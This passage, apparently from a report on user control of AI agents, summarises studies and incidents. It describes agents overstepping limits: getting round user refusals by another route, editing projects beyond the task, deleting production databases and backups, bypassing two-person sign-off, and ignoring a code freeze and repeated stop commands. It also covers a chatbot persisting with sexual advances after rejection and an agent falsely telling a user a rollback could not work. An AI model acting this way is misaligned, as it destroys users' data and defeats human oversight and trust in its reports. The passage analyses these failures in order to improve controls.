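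Refusing a request may not stop the agent from reaching the same result another way either. One interviewee who was debugging with Codex refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, apparently by another method, and the interviewee could not tell whether that method respected the original refusal. In the spreadsheet run, the manager might refuse a script that merges customers by name, and the agent might then make the same merge with its editing tool. Salerno and colleagues propose that products let users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

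Agents can also exceed the task while staying within their permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Such permissions limit where an agent can act but don't specify what the user wants done there. An approved plan could limit the agent to what the user wants, but only if the harness checked each action against the plan.

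Some people turn off permission requests altogether. Many of the researchers in *Atria Dawn* ran their agents in modes that skip permission checks, so that long runs would not stall waiting for an answer. The paper acknowledges that they did this for convenience and had not deliberately decided how much authority the agents should have.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that a request should show whether and how the user can reverse the action. This would help people save their attention for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. It would help less with the merge, because the edit might be labeled reversible and the user might see no reason to reverse it.

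### When stopping the agent does not work

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when control fails. It sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping types of failure. It also classes the system's autonomy as low if the user took part in each of the system's contributions, and high if the system acted by itself between contacts with the user. The table shows the five types of failure most relevant to inspecting, redirecting and recovering a run.

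| Type of failure | All incidents (695) | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user cannot see what the agent is doing or has done | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| The user sees the problem too late to prevent the effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or properly repair the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

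In the incidents with failed stops, the user had already recognised the problem. At an Australian telecommunications company, an incident-management program kept sending out technicians by mistake, even as staff tried to stop it. Stopping the program could not bring back technicians already on the road. At low autonomy, the failures mostly occurred in conversations, such as when a companion chatbot continued its sexual advances after users had rejected them.

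When users regained control, they generally did so from outside the conversation, for example through a second device or an administrator. In one case, a smart speaker was playing music at full volume at 2 am, and its owner could not stop it from his phone. Neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged the speaker. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that users need controls between letting an agent run and switching it off.

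Sometimes an agent acts too fast for any user control to work. A coding agent in the program Cursor deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. Even an attentive user with a stop button would probably have been too slow. The agent used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed deletion. A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the loss.

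Required approvals can also fail. When Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug, it inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the usual sign-off by two people. It deleted the environment it was working in to recreate it, and this took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

These incident reports can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened, but the counts do not show how common each failure is. An incident enters the databases only if somebody notices it and makes it public, and nobody knows how many runs ended without one. Press reports also favour dramatic losses over small errors. A newspaper is unlikely to report that two Harbor Supplies were merged into one, even if mistakes of that size are far more frequent.

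The collection is also incomplete and very broad. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of all the relevant ones. The definition of an agent covers chatbots, smart speakers and a car's driver-assistance system as well as agents that use tools. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so comparing the two columns partly means comparing older products with newer ones.

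The taxonomy cannot show whether a visible plan helps. Wang, Zhu and colleagues put cases where the user approves a plan before the run in the same high-autonomy group as cases where the user sees only a summary afterwards, because incident reports rarely contain enough detail to separate them. The databases also have no field for whether there was a checkpoint, how many actions followed the user's last input or whether anyone could undo the result. Adding these fields would make the records much more useful for studying recovery.

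### Three incidents

In July 2025, a product manager trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, asked it to move the contents of a folder into a new one. By the user's account, the command to create the new folder apparently failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file into a folder that does not exist can rename the file instead, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it. The user could not find the files, and neither could the agent when asked to put them back.

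This incident was mainly a failure to inspect. The plan, "Create a folder, then move the files into it", was sound, and a user who reviewed it would have found nothing to change. But the agent was wrong about what was on the disk from the first step onward, and the later steps looked normal. Listing the contents of the new folder before moving anything would have exposed the problem while all the files still existed. The user reconstructed this explanation from the record of the run, so the exact cause is less certain than the loss of the files.

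In February 2026, a director of alignment at Meta, who works on making AI systems act as people intend, lost control of an agent that was tidying an email inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that people can install on their own computers and instruct from a phone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues recount that the agent began deleting messages in bulk and did not stop when the director repeatedly told it to. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," the director wrote. The director had to go to the computer to end the program, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

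Here the director saw the mistake as it happened and gave the right instruction, but could not redirect the agent. The director also reported telling the agent at the outset to suggest deletions and wait for approval, and said this instruction was lost during compaction, when the software shortened the agent's history. A harness that blocked every deletion until the user approved it would have enforced the rule even after the instruction was lost. A stop button that ended the program directly would not have depended on the agent's response.

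Replit is a service for building software with an agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr. Lemkin had imposed a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues quote the agent's later admission that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The admission confirms that the instruction was still in the agent's context or that somebody had just reminded it, but it is not reliable evidence of why the agent deleted the database. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a ban typed into a prompt against other instructions, so the ban does not block the agent from acting.

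The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. A user who believed the agent might have spent days rebuilding data that still existed. Users need to know which earlier states are available to choose between repairing the damage, rolling back and starting again. Replit could have shown Lemkin a list of the saved versions next to the report of the deletion, so that he didn't have to rely on the agent's answer.
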